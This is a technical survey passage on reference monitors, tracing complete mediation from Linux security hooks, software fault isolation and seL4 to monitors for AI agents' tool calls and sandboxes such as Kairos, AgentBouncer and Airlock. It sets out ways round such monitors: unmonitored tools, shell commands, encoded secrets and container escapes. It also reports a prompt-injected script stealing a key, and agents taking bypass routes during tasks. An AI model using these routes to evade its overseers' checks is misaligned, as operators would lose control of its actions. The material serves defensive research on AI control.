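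By 2018 Linux had grown to 15.8 million lines of code with 190 LSM hooks, and still nobody had documented which functions needed which checks. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2019) built a tool, *PeX*, to infer this from the code. It starts from the known permission checks, finds other functions that wrap them, and looks for functions that these checks usually protect. This gave 9,243 pairs of a check and a function that probably needs it. If another path reaches the same function without the check, PeX reports an error. It found 36 new errors, and kernel developers confirmed 14 of them.

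One of these errors concerned symbolic links, small files that point to other files. The usual system call for reading a link has a hook for that operation. The XFS file system also let programs read a link through `ioctl`, where the only hook checked whether the program could use `ioctl` on the file. SELinux has separate rules for using `ioctl` and for reading, so a program with only the `ioctl` permission could still read the link.

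This method works only if the developers protected the function on at least one path. If they overlooked an operation on every path, the method finds no inconsistency to report. Developers have overlooked many checks. *Detecting Missing-Check Bugs via Semantic- and Context-Aware Criticalness and Constraints Inferences* (2019), which looks for all kinds of missing checks, not just permission hooks, reported 278 new cases in Linux. The kernel's maintainers accepted patches for 151 of them.

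### Putting the checks into the program

Engineers can also rewrite a program before it runs to build the checks into it. The inserted checks are called an inlined reference monitor. To enforce "no Send after FileRead", a rewriting tool adds a variable and code that sets it whenever the program reads a file. Before every Send, the tool inserts a test that halts the program if the variable is set. The tool can add checks to any operation it can recognise in the code, including ones that never reach the kernel, such as calls between parts of the program. Schneider classes such mechanisms separately from execution monitoring, and requires that the rewritten program behave like the original except that it stops before a violation.

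The monitor now sits in the same memory as the program it is supposed to control. It remains unavoidable only if the program cannot jump directly to a Send and skip the test before it, overwrite the monitor's variable, or create new code that the rewriting tool has never processed. Languages like Java prevent most of this because their rules don't let a program jump to an arbitrary address or write to arbitrary memory. Machine code has no such rules, so the rewriting tool has to impose them.

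Software fault isolation, which Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues introduced in 1993, confines a program's memory writes to a fixed region. If the region runs from `0x20000000` to `0x20FFFFFF`, the tool inserts two instructions before each write. These replace the first two digits of the address with `20` and leave the rest unchanged, so a write to `0x7A123456` goes to `0x20123456` instead. The program can still damage its own data, but it can't overwrite anything outside its region.

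A hostile program could still try to jump straight to the write and skip the two instructions. In the original design, every write takes its address from a register that the program can't use for anything else. That register always holds an address inside the region, so the write stays inside the region even if the program jumps straight to it. Later designs divide the code into blocks of equal size, allow computed jumps only to the start of a block, and keep each write in the same block as the instructions that protect it. In both cases, a separate verifier can inspect the finished machine code before it runs and reject it if a check is missing, so the rewriting tool can stay outside the trusted computing base.

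WebAssembly, a format for running untrusted code in browsers and on servers, has similar restrictions built in. A WebAssembly module has no instruction for opening a file or sending data. It can compute, use its own memory and call functions, but the program that runs it, called the host, must provide any function the module doesn't define itself. The module can't jump into the middle of a function, and the runtime checks that its memory accesses stay within bounds. If the runtime is correct, the module can therefore act on the outside world only through the functions the host provides, and a hook in each of them gives complete mediation.

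This list of functions is short and explicit, which is a great advantage over a kernel with millions of lines of code. But the host's developers still decide how much each function can do. If one function runs any shell command it receives, the module can use it to reach almost everything on the machine. Every call still goes through a check, but that check has to interpret arbitrary commands.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

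The seL4 kernel takes the idea of a small, explicit interface furthest. It has roughly ten thousand lines of code and manages only a few kinds of object, such as memory, threads and message channels. A program can act on an object only by presenting a capability, a token that the kernel stores and the program cannot forge. The kernel finds the object through the capability, so there is no separate check that a developer could forget to add.

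The correctness proof, from 2009, shows that the kernel's C code behaves as an abstract specification describes. Later proofs extended this to the machine code on some processors. They also showed that, in a suitably configured system, a program can change only the data its capabilities let it change and can't learn anything its capabilities don't let it read. These proofs cover every possible run of the kernel.

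The proofs also rest on the assumptions that the processor works as its manual describes, that the code that starts the machine hands out the right capabilities, and that devices don't bypass the kernel to write to memory. The secrecy proof doesn't cover timing, so one program might still learn something about another by measuring how long its own work takes.

For monitoring an application, the specification's narrow scope matters more than these assumptions. The specification covers memory, threads and messages, while files, emails and payments are handled by ordinary programs on top of the kernel. If a file server on seL4 fails to check which program is requesting a file, the kernel will deliver the file to an unauthorized program and still meet its specification. The proofs limit the damage, because the server can't access anything beyond its own capabilities.

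### The list of sensitive operations

Proving that every sensitive operation passes through a hook requires a definition of "sensitive", which the code doesn't contain. An instruction that changes a file's owner looks much like one that updates a counter. The difference is that people care who owns the file, so a proof can only show that the hooks cover every operation on a list that people have written.

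Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger encountered this when their tool reported that a program could keep reading a file after losing permission to do so. A program can ask the kernel to map a file into its memory and then read it there without a system call for each read. The kernel has a hook for ordinary reads but none for loading further parts of a mapped file. When the researchers asked about this inconsistency, the LSM developers replied that checking each read was optional and intended only for files that were not mapped. They documented this and did not consider the missing hook a security hole.

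Such lists also become outdated. Since 2013, Linux has let ordinary users create user namespaces, private environments in which a program has some of an administrator's powers. These powers expose parts of the kernel that ordinary users could not reach before. The kernel's developers did not add an LSM hook for creating a user namespace until 2022. Before then, a check against the existing hooks would not have revealed the omission.

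Some researchers have tried to derive the list of sensitive operations from the program itself. In 2012, Muthukumaran, Jaeger and Ganapathy proposed that a server should authorize the choices it leaves to its clients, such as which object to use and what to do with it. Their tool could find these choices in the code of a window server and a database without being given a list. People still have to judge what makes an operation sensitive, but they can set one general rule instead of making hundreds of separate decisions.

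The same qualification applies to agents. The accuracy of the corrected count of mediated paths in *Governed MCP* depends on how complete the underlying list of paths is. A runtime, like a kernel, has a finite body of code that can be searched for missing entries, but nobody has a comparable list of the harmful things a general-purpose model could do with the operations it is allowed to use.

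## Checking an agent's tool calls

The harness gives the model a short, explicit list of tools, much as a WebAssembly host gives a module a list of functions. Each tool has a name and a schema that describes the arguments it accepts. Most monitors for agents intercept tool calls before they execute, either in the harness or in a proxy between the harness and its tools.

### From request to effect

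Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe how such a monitor works. They represent whatever the policy cares about as a state s, which starts at s₀. The agent's run is a sequence of tool calls t₁, t₂, and so on. A transition function Δ takes a state and a tool call and returns the state that would follow. The policy Π maps each state to Allow or Block. When the agent issues the call tₖ in state sₖ, the monitor does the following:

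1. It intercepts the call and suspends it before it can change anything.
2. It computes the projected state s′ₖ₊₁ = Δ(sₖ, tₖ) and applies Π to it.
3. If Π returns Allow, the tool runs and the monitor commits the change, so that sₖ₊₁ = s′ₖ₊₁. If Π returns Block, the monitor refuses the call and discards the projection, so that sₖ₊₁ = sₖ. It also tells the agent about the refusal, so the agent can try something else.

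Suppose an employee asks an agent to email a contract to a vendor, and the policy forbids sending confidential data outside the company. The state could consist of a set C of files with confidential contents and a set L of files that have left the company. Π returns Block if any file is in both sets. At the start, C contains only `salaries.csv` and L is empty.

| Tool call | Projected C | Projected L | Π |
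|---|---|---|---|
| Copy `salaries.csv` to `annex.txt` | `salaries.csv`, `annex.txt` | empty | Allow |
| Email `annex.txt` to the vendor | `salaries.csv`, `annex.txt` | `annex.txt` | Block |
| Email `contract.pdf` to the vendor | `salaries.csv`, `annex.txt` | `contract.pdf` | Allow |

Although the name `annex.txt` doesn't suggest a secret, the monitor blocks the second call because Δ added the copy to C along with the original. L stays empty after the refusal, so the monitor evaluates the third call as if the agent had never attempted the second.

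This monitor is close to Schneider's security automaton, except that the agent continues after a refusal. Ligatti and colleagues call this suppressing the action. Continuing suits agents because one bad call doesn't waste an hour of work, but it also lets the agent keep looking for a call that the monitor will allow.

The monitor evaluates a prediction of what the call will do. If the copying tool also uploads a backup to an outside server and Δ leaves this out, Π receives a state in which nothing has left the company. *Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes an agent runtime with a gate in front of its tools. Yu acknowledges that the gate relies on each tool to declare the permissions it needs and offers no protection against a tool that misreports its side effects.

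A correct description of the tool can also fail if something else changes the same data while the tool is running. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* therefore works out a tool's effects from executions in which none of the agent's own processes run. Modeling the particular agent instead would make the guarantee depend on how that agent behaves.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that an attacker can't bypass the monitor, disable it or change the policy, though the attacker may know the policy and the tools. They therefore take complete mediation for granted in their results, which mainly concern policies that rest on uncertain judgements.

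Gates in working software have to combine several sources of permission. Yu's gate returns "allow", "ask" or "deny" after running its checks in a fixed order. It first checks whether the session is in planning mode, in which the agent may not change anything. It then checks protected paths and secrets, the user's saved rules, the folders the agent may use, and finally the session's default. If saved rules came first, a permission saved last week could let the agent edit files while the user believed it was only making a plan.

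Models often request several calls at once. The gate collects all the user's decisions before any approved call starts, because otherwise the user might reject the third call after the first two had already taken effect. The one deliberate gap is that if the user has chosen to bypass permissions and the classifier that screens commands fails, the command still runs.

### Four places to put the monitor

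Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, proposes a specification for monitors of this kind and compares four places to put them. Errico assumes that neither the model nor the software that orchestrates it can serve as a security boundary. Errico argues that tool calls can, because they are structured and actions must pass through tool interfaces to have effects.

In one of Errico's examples, a user asks for a summary of third-quarter sales for the company's leadership. The agent queries the customer database and then tries to email an outside partner. The agent has permission for each action, but the two actions together leak customer data.

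A protocol gateway is a proxy between the harness and its tools. Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. In MCP, a separate program called the tool server lists its tools and carries out calls to them. The harness connects to the gateway instead of the tool server, and the gateway forwards the calls it permits to the server. In the example, the gateway receives the email's recipient and text, and it can keep a record of the earlier database query. It doesn't receive the user's original request unless the harness passes it on.

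The monitor can also be a software library inside the harness that wraps each tool. There it can access the original request, the whole conversation and the agent's memory, so it has the best chance of detecting that a summary for the leadership shouldn't go to a partner. But it runs inside the orchestration software, which may be compromised under Errico's own threat model. *Governed MCP* makes the same criticism of existing safety libraries, because code that runs in the same process with the same privileges can skip the library, replace its functions or alter its verdict.

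A model that can only request tools can't do any of this, but it can still benefit from a developer's mistake. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that if a developer forgets to wrap one tool, calls to that tool silently run unchecked. A program that scans the source code can find direct calls to registered functions, but it misses calls that the software selects at run time and calls inside third-party packages.

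*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) reduces this risk by assigning each kind of action to exactly one of five gate hooks and denying any kind without an assignment. A forgotten action is therefore refused, and somebody will notice the refusal. The rule can only refuse actions that reach the runtime, though, and the paper names several operations that don't, including calls to code written in other languages.

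Kernel instrumentation places the monitor at hooks in the operating system, often with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel. The monitor can check every system call the agent's processes make, whichever tool or script caused it. Errico rates this placement as the hardest to bypass, but the calls are hard to interpret. In the sales example, the monitor would observe a connection to a mail server and a stream of encrypted bytes. It could block a forbidden address or file path, but it couldn't distinguish a customer list from a sales summary. Errico therefore does not accept a kernel monitor on its own as meeting the specification.

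Customers of a hosted agent such as ChatGPT don't control the network, the code or the machine. Errico proposes that the vendor query the customer's policy service before each tool call and wait for a response. The customer writes the policy but has to trust the vendor to submit every call for checking.

| Placement | Information available to the monitor | Actions that can escape it | What the operator must trust |
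|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway | tool names, arguments, results and earlier calls | shell commands, local file access, direct web and database connections | the network configuration that leads tool traffic to the gateway |
| Software library | all of that, plus the user's request, conversation and memory | calls from code without the wrapper, including native code | the harness and its developers |
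| Kernel instrumentation | system calls, without their purpose | processes outside the monitored machine | the kernel |
| Vendor integration | whatever the vendor passes on | any call for which the vendor omits the hook | the vendor |

These comparisons come from reasoning about designs, not tests of working systems. The list of what a gateway misses also conflicts with Errico's premise that effects must pass through tool interfaces. An agent may run a shell command through a tool, but the tool call doesn't describe everything the command will do.

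Errico recommends combining placements, with a gateway or library to interpret actions and a kernel monitor as a backstop. This helps with anything that a simple rule can forbid, such as access to a certain file. It helps less with the customer list, because if a script sends the list by a route that the gateway doesn't cover, the kernel monitor detects the traffic but can't identify its contents.

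### Counting the paths

*Governed MCP* shows what happens when somebody tests a claim of complete mediation by counting. Its author built an operating system called Anima OS, in which agents run as WebAssembly modules. A module can't write to the memory of the gateway in the kernel, so the attacks on safety libraries don't work. For the revision of July 2026, the author wrote a test program that lists the paths inside the running system. The 43 mediated and 16 unmediated paths that led the author to withdraw the original claim break down as follows:

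| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | Not mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions offered to WebAssembly agents | 18 | 15 | 3 that only return descriptive information |
| Registered MCP tools | 20 | 20 | none |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 2 that only return descriptive information, 5 that reach no protected resource, 6 that do reach one |

Ten of the 16 unmediated paths need no check, according to the author, because they have no effect on anything the policy protects. One, for instance, returns the list of available tools. The other six are gaps, and the author has postponed adding checks for them to a later release. Judging by their names, these six system calls store and fetch data, read and write database entries, and send and receive messages.

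WebAssembly agents can't make system calls, so the six gaps affect only programs that run outside the WebAssembly sandbox. The claim of complete mediation therefore holds for WebAssembly agents but not for agent programs running outside the sandbox on the same machine.

The proportion of mediated paths is a poor measure of security. Adding checks to the ten harmless paths would raise the count from 43 to 53 without closing any gaps, while an attacker might need only one of the six others. The count also covers only paths where the program makes a call and waits for the result. It leaves out flaws in the kernel or the WebAssembly compiler, and data that agents exchange through shared memory. If several agents run at once, a file path could also point to something different by the time the tool uses it than it did when the gateway checked it. The same race affected monitors at the system call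 interface.

*Governed MCP* also reports how well a monitor judges the calls that reach it. The gateway quickly checks whether the request is well formed, whether the agent may use the tool, how often the agent has used it, and whether the arguments match known attack patterns or break one of twelve fixed rules. A language model also estimates whether the call is dangerous. If that model is unavailable, the gateway refuses every call.

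The author tested the gateway on 101 tool calls he had labelled himself. It blocked 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it blocked only 10 of the dangerous calls. One missed call was a shell command that hid every file in a website's folder by renaming them. The call went through the gateway as intended, but the gateway allowed it. The language model also makes the gateway slow. The other checks take about 11 microseconds per call, while the model takes roughly a third of a second, which limits the whole system to about three checked calls per second.

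### Checks in single tools

Li and colleagues compared agents against a list from outside the field of AI, whereas a count of paths tests one system against its own list. They collected 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in the documentation and source code of agents and in the research literature. They counted a mechanism as a true counterpart only if it worked in essentially the same way and did not depend on the model following an instruction.

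They found 11 true counterparts. Another 65 mechanisms were missing altogether, 26 were present but not really enforced, for instance because the check could be avoided through another route, and 14 worked so differently that the usual reasoning about them no longer applied. Seven of the 11 are ordinary functions such as reading files. The other four are protections, including sandboxes and hooks for tool calls, and all four sit at the boundary between the agent and its host.

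Many of the 65 missing mechanisms are protections that nobody would expect from a check on tool calls, such as limits on memory use or a way to undo a half-finished task, so 65 is not a count of ways around a monitor. "Missing" means only that Li and colleagues found no counterpart, and 84 of the verdicts rest on their own analysis of documentation and design.

The researchers tested 25 mechanisms in thirteen experiments on three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls directly, which showed whether the harness would block an action regardless of the model. In others, a real model decided what to do. The researchers checked the outcome by inspecting the container afterwards rather than relying on what the tools reported. The results matched their analysis for 16 mechanisms and made it more precise for 7. The other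 two existed in a weak form, although the documentation had suggested they were missing. All the runs used the same model and particular versions of the three agents, so later versions may behave differently.

The main result for monitoring is that checks sat in individual tools rather than around the whole process, so a write refused by one tool could go through another. In some runs, a model took this route while simply pursuing its task. In their review of defences, Li and colleagues rate tool-call hooks as non-bypassable, but only for the path a check covers. Under the stricter NEAT definitions, such a hook counts as always invoked but not as non-bypassable.

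Changes within the harness can fix some of these weaknesses. In the experiments, an agent's sub-agents could write outside the permitted folder whenever their parent could. Yu's runtime gives each sub-agent a copy of the gate and a shorter list of tools. In a test, these two protections blocked a forbidden action and hid all five tools that the sub-agent might have used to get around the restriction. When Yu removed both, the action went through and the tools were visible again.

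Missing coverage is harder to repair, and developers of coding agents acknowledge such gaps. OpenAI's documentation for Codex gives an example of a hook, a script that inspects each call to the tool named Bash before it runs. Such a hook applies only to the tools it names. A developer's project note, serpro69's *0005 codex hook enforcement gap*, records that hooks could not intercept Codex's tools for reading files and searching the web. It quotes OpenAI's documentation as calling hooks "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do equivalent work with another tool. The project accepted the gap.

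*AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes a command from its outcome. It examines an agent whose policy, in one mode, requires the user's approval for a direct command to force a deletion. The analysis finds that the agent can still delete a file in its workspace on its own by other routes. The user may think the approval protects the file, when it only controls one command that deletes it.

### When checking tool calls is enough

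A monitor in the harness or a gateway can achieve complete mediation of the declared interface, so that every call to a listed tool passes through it. It covers all of the agent's actions only if four conditions hold: no tool lets the agent run its own code, no unmonitored tool has the same effect as a monitored one, the tools do what their descriptions say, and the agent has no separate access to the systems behind them.

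A customer service agent could meet these conditions. Suppose it has three tools, which look up an order, issue a refund and reply to the customer who opened the case. The policy limits refunds to 200 euros per customer per day. The monitor adds up the refunds and blocks any call that would exceed the limit. The model has no shell and no password for the payment system, so it can only send money through the refund tool. Checking tool calls is therefore enough to enforce the limit, without analysing the conversation.

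If the company later adds a tool for issuing store credit, the agent can give away value without touching the refund limit. If it adds a tool for opening web pages, the agent can send out an order history by writing it into a web address, which is Schneider's problem with the many forms of `Send`. The refund check still works in both cases, but it doesn't cover the new tools. Somebody therefore has to review what every tool can be used to do each time one is added. That is manageable for five narrow tools, but much less so for an agent that loads new tool servers while running.

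Coding agents fail the first condition by design, since running code is most of their job. Allowing only certain commands doesn't solve the problem. Even a harmless-looking command that runs a project's tests executes whatever the test files contain, and the agent can write those files.

For such agents, the monitor has to keep checking the process after the tool call begins. *AgentBouncer* does this by intercepting system calls while the tool runs, so it can block one harmful operation and let the rest of the command continue. *Stop Means Stop* describes how an operating system can force all of a confined process's network traffic through a gate, even if the developer forgot to wrap a tool. Files, shared memory and messages between processes need their own restrictions, because the network gate doesn't cover them.

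## Checking everything that leaves an isolated environment

A monitor on tool calls has to handle separately every way an agent can produce the same effect. The operator can avoid this by running the whole agent in an isolated environment, usually a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Such an environment needs only a few exits, and the operator can put the monitor on all of them. Hempel and colleagues built Kairos on this principle.

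### The exits of a virtual machine

In Kairos, the virtual machine contains the agent's harness, tools and memory, and every process the agent starts. Three channels lead out of it. The file channel connects to the user's working folder, the network channel connects to other computers, and the control channel brings in the task and returns the agent's answer to the user.

The monitor represents each operation on a channel as an event e = (ch, dir, op, obj, v), where ch is the channel, dir the direction, op the operation, obj the file or destination, and v the content. If the agent changes `README.md`, the monitor receives the same event whether the agent called an editing tool or ran `python fix.py`. The event is an outgoing write on the file channel to `README.md`, with the new text as its content. The monitor therefore covers operations by scripts that did not exist when the operator wrote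 the policy.

To enforce this, a program on the host computer performs all of the virtual machine's operations on the working folder. A firewall rule sends all outgoing network traffic to a proxy, which decrypts the requests so that the monitor can read them. Kairos does not check the agent's changes to temporary files or to its own tools inside the virtual machine, because they affect nothing outside it until something leaves through a channel.

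As with monitors in the kernel, the disadvantage is that events carry less meaning than tool calls. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that only some rules about tools can be expressed as rules about paths, destinations and values.

### What confinement guarantees and assumes

Kairos provides three guarantees, which together make up confinement:

1. Every effect that leaves the environment passes the monitor.
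2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable from outside.

These three guarantees follow from how the monitor handles events. Let σ be the sequence of events so far, and obs(σ) the sequence of effects visible from outside. The monitor uses all of σ to decide whether to release each new effect, and only released effects enter obs(σ). The guarantees hold for any agent and any way of deciding, so even a monitor that released everything would satisfy them.

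The guarantees depend on three assumptions: the monitored channels are the only connections to the outside, the model provider does not collude with an attacker, and the host and the monitor work correctly and are out of the attacker's reach.

Hempel and colleagues also exclude several kinds of harm. They do not consider an agent that exploits a flaw in the virtual machine to escape it. They leave out covert channels, which carry information through something not meant for communication, such as the timing of requests. They do not promise availability, so an agent might still stop the system from doing useful work. They also exclude harm done by the agent's answer alone. If the agent persuades the user to paste a command into a terminal outside the virtual machine, the command runs without the monitor checking it.

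### Holding an effect until more is known

Kairos is an edit automaton because its monitor can release, refuse or defer each effect. A release lets the effect out. A refusal suppresses it permanently, and the agent is informed. A deferral suppresses it for now while the agent continues working.

The policy makes most of these decisions without a language model. If an explicit rule forbids an effect, the monitor refuses it. If the values that steer the effect come from trusted sources and its destination is allowed to receive the data it carries, the monitor releases it. The monitor defers everything else to what Hempel and colleagues call a decision oracle, which can be a person, another policy program or, by default, a separate language model without tools. The oracle compares the effect with the user's task and what the agent has done so far. It can release only deferred effects, so it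 can't overturn a refusal. If the oracle fails or gives an unreadable answer, the monitor refuses the effect.

How the monitor holds an effect depends on where the effect is going:

- It stages a change to a file by applying it to a copy that only the agent can see.
- It stalls a network request if the agent doesn't need the real response, and gives the agent a stand-in response, for instance that the request succeeded.
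- It cannot hold a request for content that the agent needs, such as a web page, so the oracle has to decide before the request goes out.

Hempel and colleagues illustrate this with the guide whose instructions include installing a script that runs before each commit. In their example an attacker, Eve, wrote the guide, and the agent is working for Alice:

| What the agent or script attempts | Decision | Result |
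|---|---|---|
| The agent writes Eve's script into the repository | defer | The script exists in the agent's copy, while Alice's folder stays unchanged |
| The agent makes a commit, which runs the script | held with the earlier write | The script runs inside the virtual machine |
| The script tries to send Alice's key to Eve | refuse | The key stays in the virtual machine |
| The oracle reviews the deferred write | refuse | The monitor discards the script and informs the agent |

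The monitor had little evidence at the first step, but the script's behaviour provided it two steps later. Checking only the code's formatting could have let the oracle release the script into Alice's folder.

However, the evidence has to appear while the monitor is still holding the effect. Kairos resolves all deferred effects by the end of the task. If the agent had installed the script and finished without making a commit, the oracle would have had to decide without observing the script run. If Eve had written the script to wait a week before stealing anything, the oracle would have had to decide before the theft.

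Holding an effect also complicates the agent's later steps, which may build on the staged files or on a stand-in response. The monitor has to hold those steps too and resolve them together. It can discard the files, but it can't remove the record of writing them from the model's context, which it has no access to, so it sends the agent a notice that the effect never took place. The prototype can keep only one such group of effects open at a time, so it has to resolve that group early if another effect needs holding.

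### How well the monitor decides

Hempel and colleagues tested the decisions on three sets of simulated tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the material the agent reads. The largest, AgentDojo, has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks whose legitimate steps are hard to predict. In AutoDojo, the attacker rewrites each instruction over six rounds to get past the defence. An attack succeeds if the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

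| Test and agent model | Successful attacks without Kairos | Successful attacks with Kairos | Tasks completed without Kairos, no attack | Tasks completed with Kairos, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

To measure the value of deferral, the researchers also ran AgentDojo with a strict monitor that refused every effect the policy would have deferred. Attack success changed by no more than the normal variation between runs, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks when there was no attack. So on this test the fixed policy stopped the attacks, and deferral and the oracle let the agent complete more of its tasks.

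Deferral reduced task completion more on AgentDyn. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without a defence. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, but those that continued past two or more kept 62%, probably because each stand-in response makes it harder for the agent to plan its next step.

These figures measure only authorization. The tools in all three tests are simulated objects in a program's memory, so no virtual machine separated them from the outside world. The researchers connected Kairos through an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event with the tool's name and arguments, and the policy specified which argument of each tool was the destination. A monitor at a real boundary would have to infer this information from web requests and file operations, so its decisions might be worse. The tests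 also include no attacks in which every step is legitimate on its own.

These tests also assumed that agents would not disguise data. Kairos recognises a secret by finding its text in an outgoing request, so an agent could defeat this check by encoding the text first. Hempel and colleagues exclude such agents from their claims about authorization, although confinement still holds for such agents. Low attack rates on AgentDojo are therefore evidence about agents that an attacker has misled, but provide little evidence about a model that deliberately works against the monitor.

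In a separate test on real file operations and requests, Kairos's checks at the boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each permitted network request. These delays are very short compared with the time a model takes to respond, but they don't include the oracle, whose calls increased the number of tokens by 17.7% in runs without attacks.

### Checking system calls while a tool runs

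*AgentBouncer* puts its boundary closer to the agent's tools. The tools run in a container, an isolated environment that shares the host's kernel. The agent and the monitor run outside the container. When a tool makes a system call that involves files, programs, processes or the network, the kernel passes the call to the monitor and waits for a decision. If the monitor denies the call, the tool receives a permission error.

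One test used a malicious tool called `validate_patch`, which checked a code change as described and then silently deleted a system file containing group passwords. Both the tool call and its output looked harmless. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent still completed its task. AgentSentinel, an earlier system that observes events such as deletions and kills the process responsible, flagged the deletion as malicious only after the file was gone. Across the whole evaluation, 24 attacks took full effect even though AgentSentinel killed the process.

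Because system calls don't reveal the content of encrypted traffic, AgentBouncer blocks all direct outside connections and forces traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests, much as Kairos does.

A typical task produced about 28,000 decisions, far too many for a language model to make. A list of 60 permitted kinds of access settled almost 97% of them, and stored earlier decisions settled nearly all the rest. A language model made about eight decisions per task, weighing how necessary each operation was for the task against how safe it was. Even so, the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60.

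The monitor reduced the share of successful attacks from 99.41% to 10.59% across 340 attack cases. When not under attack, the monitored agent completed 72.94% of its programming tasks, about the same as without the monitor. When the researchers removed the language model and denied everything not on the list, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its tasks. As with the strict version of Kairos, fixed rules gave good security but made the agent nearly useless. The two systems' attack success rates are not comparable because the attacks, tasks and models were different.

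Many of the successful attacks consisted of operations that were not clearly harmful, such as reading a configuration file. Others succeeded because the language model didn't receive enough information. When an attack added malicious code to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal, the model's input showed which file was changing but not the new code. Five of these 20 attacks succeeded. A monitor that also inspected the content would have a better chance of catching them.

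AgentBouncer needs more trusted parts than Kairos. It assumes that the kernel, the installed system programs and the agent's harness are sound, and the harness has to notify it whenever a tool starts or finishes. Kairos works with an unmodified agent and doesn't trust anything inside the virtual machine, including its kernel.

### Why the agent must have no other way to act

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives a mathematical account of what isolation adds to a gate. In this design, the operator writes a condition C that must hold at every moment, for instance that the agent has committed at most 2,000 euros. For each tool T there is also a model D, which lists the states that a call could produce. To run the tool with input i from state s, the agent has to supply a proof of

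for every state s′: if D(i, s, s′), then C(s′).

The proof must show that every outcome the model allows satisfies the condition. It must also show that the model allows at least one outcome, since otherwise the statement would be vacuously true for a call about which the model contains no information. Because the agent may not know the exact state, the proof must hold for every permitted state that matches what the agent can observe. A small program checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, but checking it is easy.

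Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros so far and wants to make a payment of up to 600. The statement reduces to 900 + 600 ≤ 2,000, which is easy to prove. For a payment of 1,200 euros the statement is false, so no correct proof exists and the payment doesn't go through. Before each payment, the gate enters the maximum amount in a ledger, and the payment provider must not charge more than that amount. Spending therefore never exceeds the total in the ledger, which never exceeds the budget.

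Suppose the agent also has a copy of the company's card number and spends 1,500 euros directly. The ledger still shows 900 euros, but the real total is 2,400, even though every proof the gate accepted was correct. If the operator extended the model D to include direct payments by the agent, every call could end with the budget exceeded, so no proof would succeed and the gate would have to refuse every call.

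The solution is to isolate the agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* requires that nothing the agent does outside approved calls can change the world, the gate's records or a tool that is already running. A running tool may receive nothing from the agent except the input fixed at the start, and what happens during the call must not depend on the agent's other activity. Write E^α(i, s, s′) if the tool can lead from s to s′ while agent α is present, and E^•(i, s, s′) if it can do so while all of the agent's processes are switched off. Under isolation, the paper proves that for every agent α,

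E^α(i, s, s′) implies E^•(i, s, s′).

Every outcome possible with the agent is also possible without it. Engineers therefore need to establish what a tool does only once, with no agent running, and the result holds for every agent they later connect, honest or hostile.

Isolation is sufficient for this result but not necessary. An agent could keep direct access to a service if nothing it could do there would violate the condition and the models accounted for that access. In practice, it's usually easier to remove the agent's access to something, such as a card number, than to analyse everything the agent could do with it.

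The proof also leaves some judgements to people or models. In the paper's travel agency example, one condition is that the agent may book only hotels rated at least seven out of ten by a language model that both parties chose in advance. The gate can prove that a hotel has the rating, but not that the hotel is any good, and a hotel could write its description to get a favourable rating. It is also an open question whether agents can find the required proofs quickly enough for everyday work.

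### When the isolation itself fails

Both the theorem and Kairos assume isolation, but someone still has to build an environment with no other exits. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents in which agents used configuration mistakes and software bugs to escape from containers and virtual machines. An agent that takes over the host can bypass the monitor, change its policy or alter its logs.

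They therefore distrust the host as well. They run the agent in one virtual machine and the monitor in another, and the processor and its firmware protect each machine's memory from the other machine and from the host. The agent's machine has two external devices, one for network connections and one for files, and the monitor's machine handles requests to both. Even if the agent takes complete control of its own operating system, its requests still have to go through the monitor. The monitor also keeps the user's passwords and access keys, so an agent that reached the network by another route would not have them.

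*Tracekit Box* (2026) is closer to Kairos. It treats everything in the virtual machine as hostile but trusts the host. A separate program allows or blocks each command before it starts and signs a record of the result.

| Design | What it assumes may be hostile | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBouncer | tools, repositories and the text the agent reads | kernel, installed system programs, harness, monitor, model provider |
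| Kairos | everything in the virtual machine | host, isolation layer, monitor, model provider |
| Tracekit Box | everything in the virtual machine | host, proxy, the program that decides and signs |
| Airlock | the agent's virtual machine and the host | processor, firmware, the monitor's virtual machine |

Airlock's trusted computing base includes a whole kernel and several services in the monitor's virtual machine. A bug in how they handle the agent's requests could still give the agent control of the monitor. The protection also reduces speed. On a development board that approximates the intended hardware, the network connection between the two machines transferred data 51 to 70% more slowly than a connection within one machine.

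Operators can at least test for forgotten exits. *Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents under strict security settings, runs probes in each sandbox before the agent starts. Some attempt a forbidden operation directly. Others try to get around the restriction, for instance by starting a shell within a shell or connecting to a numerical address to bypass the proxy. The rest confirm that permitted operations still work. Such probes catch many mistakes, but like the Air Force's tiger teams, they can't prove that no exit remains.

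### Covert channels

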